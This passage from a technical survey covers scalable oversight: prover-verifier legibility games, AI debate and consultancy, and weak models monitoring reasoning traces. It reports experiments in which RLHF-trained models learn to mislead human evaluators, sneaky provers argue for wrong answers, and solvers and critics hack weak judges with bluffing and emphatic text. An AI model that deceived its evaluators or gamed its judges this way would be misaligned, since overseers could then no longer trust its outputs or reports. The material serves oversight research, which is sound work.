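These results give a designer a rough guide, but they don't establish exact limits. Legibility could fail anywhere in the large gap between about 1/60 and equal size. Kirchner and colleagues also tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the verifier at 1/1,000, so better settings might have worked for the smallest and largest ones. Above all, the experiment can't show what a prover would do with a step that its verifier could never follow, because grade-school maths contains nothing that is permanently beyond a small model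 or an adult reader.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved roughly 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from correctness training, which would put the starting model near 40%.

Several features of the experiment may have made the tax larger than necessary. The helpful prover shared its weights with the sneaky one, and its accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The solution also had to serve as both the model's working-out and the finished proof. A person who had to solve a hard problem by writing only polished sentences would probably do worse too. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but more legible. Comparing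 that prover with the helpful one when both solve 60% of the problems would show how much the verifier contributed.

Later work suggests that the tax can be much smaller. When Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded a speaker only for reasoning that listeners could continue to the same answer, average accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points for one model and 2.2 for another. These listeners were about as large as the speaker, so the tax doesn't arise only with weak listeners. Adding correctness to the same reward didn't work because the two goals interfered with each other. They then trained the models in a separate round on the final answers alone, leaving the reasoning out of the loss. Averaged over four benchmarks, the resulting models were only about 1 and 1.6 points less accurate than models trained purely for correctness.

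*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether a verifier model can tell from the reasoning alone which answer the speaker will give. Training only for correct answers didn't reliably improve this measure, but adding it to the reward did, with no loss of final accuracy. On tasks where the reasoning scored badly, models trained without any written reasoning improved about as much, so the text may have contributed little to the answers. This verifier's task is easier than in a prover-verifier game because it only has to identify the speaker's answer, not judge whether that answer is correct.

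### Leaving the solver alone

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the prover's work between two models. Kim and Lee first train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, reads the solver's working and rewrites it for the verifier. The translator plays both of the prover's roles, a faithful one in which it must keep the solver's answer and a sneaky one in which it must argue for a wrong answer.

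This also relaxes Kirchner and colleagues' completeness condition, which requires the prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept correct solutions, because a model can write checkable solutions to some problems and get others wrong.

They used Llama-2-7B as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, and tested accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems:

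| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator lost very little accuracy, but this was almost inevitable because its prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator did so 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee didn't test with people whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check, which is the important question.

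The 22.3% also comes from an unfavorable test of the older game. Kim and Lee's version differed from the original in its models, loss, prompts and training algorithm, and it ended at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They suggest it may have done badly partly because the prover could not reason before writing its proof. A fairer test would give the ordinary prover a private scratchpad and the same amount of training as the solver and translator together.

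A translation is "faithful" here if it has the same final answer as the solver's, though it may reach that answer by another route. It can help someone check the answer without showing how the solver found it. The translator also has to argue for the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of its answers on the test problems. Kim and Lee partly address this by penalizing above-average verifier scores when the solver was wrong. After training, though, a reader sees every answer in the same tidy format and isn't told which ones are wrong.

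Kim and Lee also tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters and saw limited improvement in legibility, though this was a preliminary experiment that they judged by eye. The result agrees with the earlier finding that shrinking the verifier can stop helping, but the two are hard to compare. Kim and Lee's smaller verifier was still a fourteenth of the translator's size, a far smaller gap than the thousandfold gap in compute that worked for Kirchner and colleagues. The verifier and translator also came from different model families, so their sizes are only a rough guide to their relative ability.

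### Where clarity becomes omission

In the ages problem, the starting model's solution is short and correct but hard to follow. It begins "It follows that Shawna is currently 3² = 9 years old" without mentioning Aliya. By round 1, the helpful prover has added the steps a reader needs by giving Aliya's age, explaining that Shawna is three times as old, and multiplying. In round 5, it keeps all those steps and drops only padding, such as "From the problem description".

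Kim and Lee's translator went further. In their example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The translator's first version is wordy, with five headed steps, but it includes the final sum, 42 + 126 = 168. By round 8, it calculates that the library lent 126 books today and then writes "Answer: 168". Kim and Lee describe this version as getting straight to the point, but it leaves out the addition that produces the answer.

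The sneaky solution from the same round shows why that matters. It goes through the same two steps, reaches 126 and gives that as the answer. The two solutions now differ little except in the last number. A reader can tell which is right only by noticing that the question asks for a total and doing the addition. That is easy with library books, but in a harder problem the missing step might be the one the reader needed explained.

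The reward allows this because the verifier can presumably add 42 and 126 itself, so the prover earns no extra reward by writing the sum down. The shortened solution works as a cue for the verifier to fill in the missing step. Shortness, tidy headings and a high verifier score can't reveal that gap. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores text by how much it helps a weaker model reach the answer, but that score would also miss the gap if the weaker model could do the sum.

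A designer can look for such gaps by pairing helpful and sneaky solutions to the same problem and finding where they first disagree. In the ages problem, the round 3 sneaky solution first differs from a helpful one at Shawna's age, and the reader can check that line against the question. In the library problem, the two solutions don't disagree until the answer. If this pattern becomes common as training goes on, the solutions are losing content that readers need, and the designer should go back to an earlier round or try a verifier that can't fill in the missing steps.

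## Choosing the judge in debate and human feedback

The shortened library solution left out the final sum, and its verifier had no reason to object. An opponent rewarded for finding faults might have pointed out the omission. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018, partly because a judge may be able to assess a flaw it would never have found alone. If so, a designer can use a weaker judge, because the opponent helps find the flaws.

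### How a verdict becomes a reward

The two sides in a debate are usually copies of one model, and each can respond to the other's earlier arguments over two or three rounds. Consultancy has only one adviser. Experimenters usually assign it the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when they have done so.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) rewarded each debater according to the judge's confidence in its side, regardless of which answer was correct. If the judge ends up 80% confident in one side, that debater earns 0.8 and its opponent 0.2.

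Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) resembles consultancy in that nobody argues the other side. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model trains to get higher predicted ratings. Consultancy is a harsher test, because the adviser often has to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen.

With the right and wrong answers assigned equally often,

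consultancy accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted) + ½ × (share of wrong answers rejected)

Suppose half of an adviser's answers are right, and a judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then 70%. If training makes the adviser more persuasive, the acceptance rate for right answers has less room to rise than the rate for wrong ones. The rates might become 90% and 70%, which would lower accuracy to 60%. If the adviser always persuaded the judge, accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

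Training debaters to be more persuasive raises the judge's accuracy only if it helps the side with the right answer more than the other side. Debate therefore relies on the truth being easier to argue for, which may depend on the judge.

### Judges who can't see the evidence

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues asked questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The debaters and consultants could read the story. The judges saw only the arguments, in which a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word. These were the results with GPT-4-Turbo arguing:

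| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers made the speakers more persuasive without training them, mainly by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. As persuasiveness rose, the judges' accuracy went up in debate and down in consultancy, where the advisers with wrong answers gained the most.

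The more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations, and longer ones, while weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations. The judge's accuracy fell when the researchers took quotations away, and was highest when the debaters could only quote, which gave the judge evidence it didn't have to take on trust. So the debaters' own arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one.

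Model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so the researchers capped each debater at 150 words a round. Extra rounds didn't make the judges more accurate. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became much less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about the same. People were better than models at judging when they were right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those.

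Arnesen and colleagues used similar questions but did train the speakers, starting from a small model, Llama-3-8B. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, was far more capable than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was not having the story. Training the speakers raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points in debate, with no clear trend in consultancy.

After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while consultants used 70% fewer quotations, though that second figure varied a lot between transcripts. In the consultants' second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first. The researchers then showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. Its verdicts on the different versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's, but for consultants the correlation was 0.51. The consultants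 had therefore probably learned some tricks that worked mainly on their own judge. A designer can run this check on any trained speaker with little effort.

To see how much of the benefit came from rebuttal, Arnesen and colleagues compared four formats:

| Format | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants on opposite sides, scored separately and averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants in one transcript | 75% |
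| Debate | 77% |

Letting the judge hear two consultants, who never saw each other's arguments, accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate. The other two points could come from rebuttal or from the difference in training. Debates with only one round, which left no chance to reply, were just as accurate as debates with two rounds.

Kenton and colleagues found the same advantage for debate on two more sets of reading questions. However, Gemma-7B, the weakest of their four judges, did no better after a debate than when it guessed without the article. Every judge did best when it read the article itself, so the simplest remedy for a judge that lacks information is to give it the article.

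### Judges who have the evidence and can't use it

Kenton and colleagues included some tasks, such as maths, logic and science questions, that had no article hidden from the judge. In these, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and was usually just less capable than they were. The debaters were instances of Gemini Pro 1.5.

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
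| Gemma-7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Lower |

This looks like the middle range that appeared with verifiers. The weakest judge apparently couldn't follow the arguments, and the strongest was as capable as the debaters and had little to learn from them. But the evidence for a middle range is thin, since one of the two judges in it showed no clear gain. Debate did beat consultancy on these tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time.

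Better arguing did not help much either. Choosing the best of four arguments made the debaters more persuasive but did not make the judge noticeably more accurate, and going from one round to three made no significant difference. Stronger debaters improved accuracy mostly on the reading questions, where the judge depended on them for evidence.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to ordinary use. On the tasks without an article, that answer was right 84% of the time, but the judge was equally convinced whether the answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge was much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat more likely to reject right ones. That is probably better for training, because rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong one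 teaches the speaker to repeat it.

### What hurried evaluators reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give the clearest case of a limited judge making a model's messages worse. They trained small language models with RLHF and had people check the models' answers before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators had three minutes to check the choice against the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and the evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

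The training reward came from stand-ins for these evaluators. For the passages, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programs, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

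| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while the models barely got better at the tasks, so a developer who looked only at approval would have overestimated their progress.

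The evaluators kept up their effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. The model's output had changed. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant. After training, its arguments were consistent, with more believable invented evidence and subtler errors of cause and effect. Its incorrect programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code fell back on simple tests, which the programs usually passed.

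When the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often. Flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, therefore caused most of the damage. The study is weaker evidence about how good an evaluator has to be, because the researchers did not vary the evaluators' skill or time. It shows that text optimised for a crude stand-in can fool real people, much as a sneaky prover's solutions did.

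### Adding an opponent during training

None of those models faced an opponent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent protects a weak judge over a long training run. RLAIF is RLHF with a language model giving the feedback, and reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. A solver from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family worked on competition-style maths problems. The judge, a smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with frozen weights, voted eight times on whether each answer was correct, and the solver's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the solver model also played a critic, which wrote a short case against the solution before the judge voted and received a reward of 1 − r.

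Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. The solutions filled with text meant to sway the judge, and the judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The gain was small, but accuracy also held up after the peak instead of collapsing, which matters more in practice because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

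The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Its knowledge stayed the same, which makes this an unusually clean test of reasoning ability. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the weakened judge even faster than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, but less than it had with the normal judge. When the solver could also answer the critic, accuracy came close to the level reached with the normal judge and a critic alone. The normal judge gained nothing from that extra round. This is the best evidence that a critic can make up for a weak judge.

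The arguments themselves got worse, however. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, often misquoting the solution, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. The solver's replies became just as emphatic and included accusations against the critic. Only the mathematics in the opening solution improved, so readers of the transcript should be wary of relying on the exchange that follows.

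Even with the normal judge, critiques in early runs without a word limit grew longer until the critic won almost every time. The researchers think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. Their limit of up to 150 words worked, but it can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

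A further test suggests that an honest opponent may not be enough, because it can fail to convince the judge even when it can identify the correct verdict. The critic became accurate when the researchers trained it to classify solutions as right or wrong itself, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy.

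### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared five pairs of models without training them. The stronger model in each pair solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution, and the weaker one judged it. In debates, another copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. The last column covers correct verdicts only.

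| Stronger model and judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in score with a critic | How often the judge checked the solution itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, programs | 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programs | 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
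| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |

The two judges that solved the fewest problems gained as much from a critic as any other judge. They could check a specific objection, for instance by testing the critic's alternative rule on the puzzle. The two judges that gained nothing checked less when they had a critic, and summarised its opinion as evidence. Their critics were also no better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judges had little to gain from them.

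This pattern is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, and different models were tested on different tasks. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. A simpler prompt cut the first pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Still, the pattern gives a designer two things to measure before training: whether the critic is a better classifier than the judge, and whether the judge still checks solutions after reading a critique. The number of problems the judge can solve alone seems less informative.

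The solver's replies to the critic made almost no difference in these tests, but they helped the weakened judge in the training experiment, possibly because the trained critics had learned to bluff and the solver could correct them. A single critique may therefore be enough when scoring finished answers, but training against a weak judge may also require a reply.

Weak judges can also do better when advisers cooperate than when they compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreements step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, while the stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Agreement is also risky because the judge would get no warning if both advisers had the same misconception.

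People may benefit more than weak models do from hearing an opposing debater. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments to non-experts, around half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 went from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance.

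So experiments with model judges may underestimate how much debate can help people. But a judge with 57.6% accuracy would provide a poor training signal, because the wrong side would still win more than four times in ten. Groups of people did better, with weighted voting raising their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while groups of models did not improve significantly.

### How far behind the judge can fall

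Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put a number on this. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, on a scale borrowed from chess. They also gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, based on how often it won. In either case

chance that the judge wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((debater's rating − judge's rating) ÷ 400))

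The researchers expected skill at a task to stay flat until a model is able enough to attempt it, then rise with general ability, and level off once no further improvement is possible. On questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions, a model's rating as a judge rose with its general ability, while its rating as a debater hardly changed. Within that range of ability, it was therefore worth using a better judge, and a more capable debater wasn't much more dangerous. On one of the other question sets, however, both ratings were mostly flat.

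When one model leads another by 400 points in general ability, users prefer its replies about 91% of the time. Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across such a gap, even with the best number of intermediate models between judge and debater. A judge who guesses is right half of the time, so the debate barely helped. Success rates in their three other oversight games were only 9% to 14%, but this doesn't show that debate is safer, because a random player in those games almost never wins. The debaters were also only prompted, and training them against the judge could make them harder to judge.

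### Arguments with one hidden error

A capable, honest debater can still lose if it can't find the flaw in the other side's argument. Suppose the debate is about whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of those claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one without factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. If it has to choose one claim to challenge, it will usually choose a true one and lose.

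This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. A more capable judge helps only if it can factor the number on its own. Making the claims readable doesn't help, because each of the 100 claims is already short and clear.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different set of rules. One debater, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, no longer has to pick out the false claim and instead gives each one a probability of being true. With 100 claims and one unknown error, the estimator can assign 99% to each. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, which it can't do because it can't locate the error either. If the prover hides the error again among 100 smaller claims in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/100², or one in 10,000.

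The guarantee applies to idealised debaters and assumes that small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer. The argument about the prime doesn't meet that condition, because one false claim in a hundred overturns it. A designer can apply the same standard to any long explanation by asking whether its conclusion would still hold if one unchecked step were false.

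## Using a weaker model to read a reasoning trace

Most of the explanations that language models write are reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, which a model writes while it works out an answer. These traces have no judge or opponent. Developers often train models to reason by rewarding only the final answer, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that such a reward doesn't depend on how the model reached that answer.

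The model itself is the one reader that still affects the reward. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the model reads its own trace as it writes, and a trace that helps it leads to more right answers. This listener is exactly as capable as the speaker, has the same knowledge, and adapts perfectly, because the two share one set of weights. If the model can do a step silently, writing it down doesn't increase the reward.

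Emmons and colleagues argue that when a task is hard enough, a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed. The trace should therefore contain the steps that the model can't do without writing them down, but a weaker model reading the trace may also need steps that the first model didn't have to write.

### A curve instead of a single score

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Dani Roytburg, Shreya Sridhar and Daphne Ippolito look for such gaps with two weak models, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B. They take a trace that led to the right answer and give a weak model the problem with the first three sentences of the trace, then the first six, and so on to the end. Each time, the weak model continues from there to its own answer, and its accuracy at each point forms a curve.

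The researchers summarise the curve with two numbers, first-order and second-order transfer utility. Plainer names are average benefit and evenness:

average benefit = mean accuracy over all points on the curve

evenness = −Σ h(x) log h(x) ÷ log(number of points)

Here h(x) is the share of traces where the weak model first gets the right answer at point x, excluding traces where it never does. Evenness is 1 if these first successes are spread equally along the trace, and 0 if they all come at the same point.

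The real curves have 50 points. Here is an invented example with five, in which a weak model that has found the right answer always keeps it:

| Kind of trace | 20% shown | 40% | 60% | 80% | All | Average benefit | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds up steadily | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Skips steps, then gives the answer | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 28% | 0.20 |
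| Gives the answer at the start | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 92% | 0.20 |

For the steady trace, the average benefit is (20 + 40 + 60 + 80 + 100) ÷ 5 = 60%. A fifth of the first successes come at each point, so the evenness is 1. Traces that state the answer early have the highest average benefit, because the weak model can just copy it, but their evenness is low. Traces that don't help until the last line have the same low evenness, so a designer needs both numbers to identify the traces that state the answer early.

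Neither number subtracts what the weak model would get right without the trace. The researchers report comparing the large models only on problems that all of them had solved, which keeps this baseline the same for each model. Otherwise, the most accurate models' traces would score lower just because those models had solved more of the hard problems.

### Accuracy, length and early answers

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admissions test. Half of the models are shown here:

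| Model | Accuracy | Rank for average benefit | Rank for evenness | Tokens per maths trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 581 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 2,164 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 3,456 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 684 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 4,471 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 593 |

Across all models and datasets, accuracy and average benefit to weak readers had a correlation of −0.39. The published margin of error is narrow (−0.42 to −0.36), but it comes from resampling the traces of these same 12 models, so it doesn't show how well the pattern would hold for others. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model and the second least helpful to weak readers, fits the pattern best. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 don't fit it at all, which shows that a model can be accurate and still help weak readers.

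Those two models also write much longer traces than GPT-OSS-120B, and average benefit rises with length (a correlation of 0.68). That isn't necessarily a flaw in the measure, since spelling out a step takes words. But length explains much of the original ranking on maths and science. When the researchers removed its effect, the new ranking had a correlation with the old one of only 0.41 on maths and 0.44 on science, compared with 0.80 on the LSAT questions. The correlation between accuracy and average benefit hardly changed, at −0.37.

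Some traces may also score well because the answer appears before the end. To check, the researchers recalculated average benefit using only the part of each trace before the answer first appears. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth place on maths, from second to ninth on science and from first to fourth on the LSAT. DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top three on all of them, so it is the more convincing exception. GPT-OSS-120B came last on maths and science.

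Traces that ended in a wrong answer provide another check, because copying from them can't help. The weak models did 33 percentage points worse on average with these traces, but still did best with traces from roughly the same models as before.

The choice of reader had little effect on how the models ranked. Rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B had an average correlation of 0.90, and on a set of 151 maths problems, rankings from Phi-3-Mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.92. The scores changed much more. On those problems, the 12 models' traces scored between 0.49 and 0.75 with Phi-3-Mini as the reader, and between 0.83 and 0.98 with Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason at length. A capable reader can therefore rank models fairly well while making all their traces look nearly complete. As with simulators, the reader should be about as capable as the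 intended audience.

The reader should also come from a different model family than the models whose traces it reads. When Qwen2.5-14B read the maths traces, models built on Qwen rose by an average of two places in the ranking, perhaps because their wording was similar to text it was trained on.

### From finishing a trace to finding its mistakes

An overseer has to notice when a trace is wrong, which is a different skill from finishing a correct one. Roytburg and colleagues therefore gave weak models whole traces and asked whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the faulty traces were real failures on problems that most of the large models got wrong. The others were originally correct, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted an error and carried it through to the answer.

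On maths, Phi-3-Mini was better at checking models whose traces had a high average benefit. The researchers measured this with F1, which combines the share of faulty traces that Phi-3-Mini flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. The correlation between F1 and average benefit was 0.85 for planted errors and 0.81 for real ones, or 0.75 and 0.58 after adjusting for length. Testing with planted errors alone would have missed a weakness on GPT-OSS-120B's traces, where Phi-3-Mini scored 0.83 on planted errors but only 0.47 on real ones. On DeepSeek-R1's traces, it scored 0.90 and 0.85.

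The link was weaker elsewhere. When the researchers planted errors in LSAT traces, a higher average benefit was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. On the science questions, no link remained after adjusting for length, and the monitors did little better than guessing. Extra steps can make up for weak reasoning but not for missing knowledge. A reader who doesn't know the value of a physical constant, for example, can't tell from a clear derivation whether the model has used the right one.

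A monitor can also be too weak for the maths. Llama-3.2-1B did worse than guessing at detecting planted errors, and its F1 was lower for models whose traces had a higher average benefit. So the same small model may show which traces are easier to continue but be useless for checking them. The researchers acknowledge that these results are only correlations, so training a model to raise its average benefit might not make its errors easier to find.

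### When a strong model does the reading

Emmons and colleagues had a strong reader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate traces for legibility and coverage, using only hard questions that the models had answered correctly. All five models they tested scored at least 95% on both measures. GPT-OSS-120B, which came eleventh out of 12 with weak readers, scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage.

The two results can both be right. A trace gets full marks for coverage if someone with the questioner's expertise could reach the answer without adding any non-trivial steps. The rater has to judge which steps that person would find trivial, and a strong model may overlook a gap because it fills the gap so easily. Emmons and colleagues checked that the ratings fell when they deleted paragraphs or an important step from a good trace, but they didn't measure whether people could use the highly rated traces.

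A low average benefit to the weak readers, on the other hand, may exaggerate how hard a trace is for an expert to follow, because someone who asks graduate-level science questions can fill gaps that a model with a billion parameters can't. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test people either. For an expert, the true difficulty probably lies between the two measures.

Strong raters seem better suited to detecting gibberish, but a faulty set-up can mislead them too. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) had GPT-4o grade traces from DeepSeek-R1 and reported that many were illegible. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the experiment with the same code but a different company hosting R1. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of traces scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero.

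The model also gave fewer wrong answers with the new host, 29% compared with 40%. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. The original host had probably been running a damaged version of the model. Jose replied, agreeing that this had contaminated his results. He also mentioned other feedback that the grader had marked down some traces that were readable but hard to follow. He still thinks a model might be able to use text that people can't monitor. Anyone who finds strange traces should first check that the model is performing as well as it should.

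Even a readable trace may not show which of its steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut traces after each step and had the model that wrote them complete the reasoning 50 times from each cut. They called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the trace's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, a remark about rechecking the problem setup had no effect, while a very similar remark about the coordinates of point A raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

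Only about 2% of the steps in the main test were consequential, and other models had great difficulty identifying them from the text. The best judge without special training, which was about 16 times the size of the model that wrote the traces, scored a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on traces with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on traces with right ones. An auditor who wants to know which steps to check should therefore resample the trace, if possible, instead of asking a strong model to read it.

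However, this measure doesn't count a step as consequential if it states an intermediate result that the model would have reached whatever it wrote next, even if the answer depends on that result. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to know how much each step adds to the chance of reaching the answer. When they gave a small model questions about ethical judgement with a hint towards one answer, 15% of its traces contained a consequential step, compared with 58% without the hint. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but the hint had mostly settled the answer in advance.

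### Traces that lead other models astray

A trace can also influence a reader without giving it a way to check the conclusion. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) removed any explicit statement of the answer from reasoning traces, then gave the same traces to five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On 100 medical calculations, the rate at which the models agreed with each other rose from 25% to as much as 66%.

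Some of this was agreement on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B was right 43% of the time with its own traces but only 24% with traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model improved from 14% to 34% when it read traces from the much larger QwQ-32B. Another model's trace can therefore help a weak reader or hurt a strong one. Average benefit is a safer measure than agreement because it counts only right answers, though it doesn't show whether the reader would have rejected a wrong answer.

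Pal and colleagues also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate traces from four set-ups. The raters tended to prefer the traces that produced more agreement among models. They rated only how clear the reasoning seemed and didn't have to use it, partly because most lacked the medical expertise to do so. Four set-ups are too few to establish a trend. The result justifies testing whether agreement between models predicts what people can do with a trace, but not yet assuming that it does.

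### Length penalties

Developers often penalise long traces because every token costs money. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured what this does to GPT-OSS-120B. Their penalty applied only when all of the model's attempts at a question were correct, and only to attempts longer than the median. A strong model then rated the traces for legibility and coverage from 0 to 4, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings and took the square root:

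| Test questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Competition maths | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| Broad academic knowledge | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The losses look small, but a strong rater may miss some of the gaps that would trouble a weaker reader. We would also expect these losses when the listener is the model itself, since the steps it can most easily leave out are the ones it can do without writing them down.

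To repair the damage, Anwar and colleagues rewarded traces for containing information about the output that follows them. For each question, the model writes several traces and outputs, and

reward = [log p(output | its own trace) − log(average p(output | trace) over all the traces)] ÷ length of the output

where p is the model's own probability for the output, given the question and a trace. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 on average over all the traces, the part in square brackets is log 4, or about 1.39. A trace that would fit any of the outputs equally well earns about zero.

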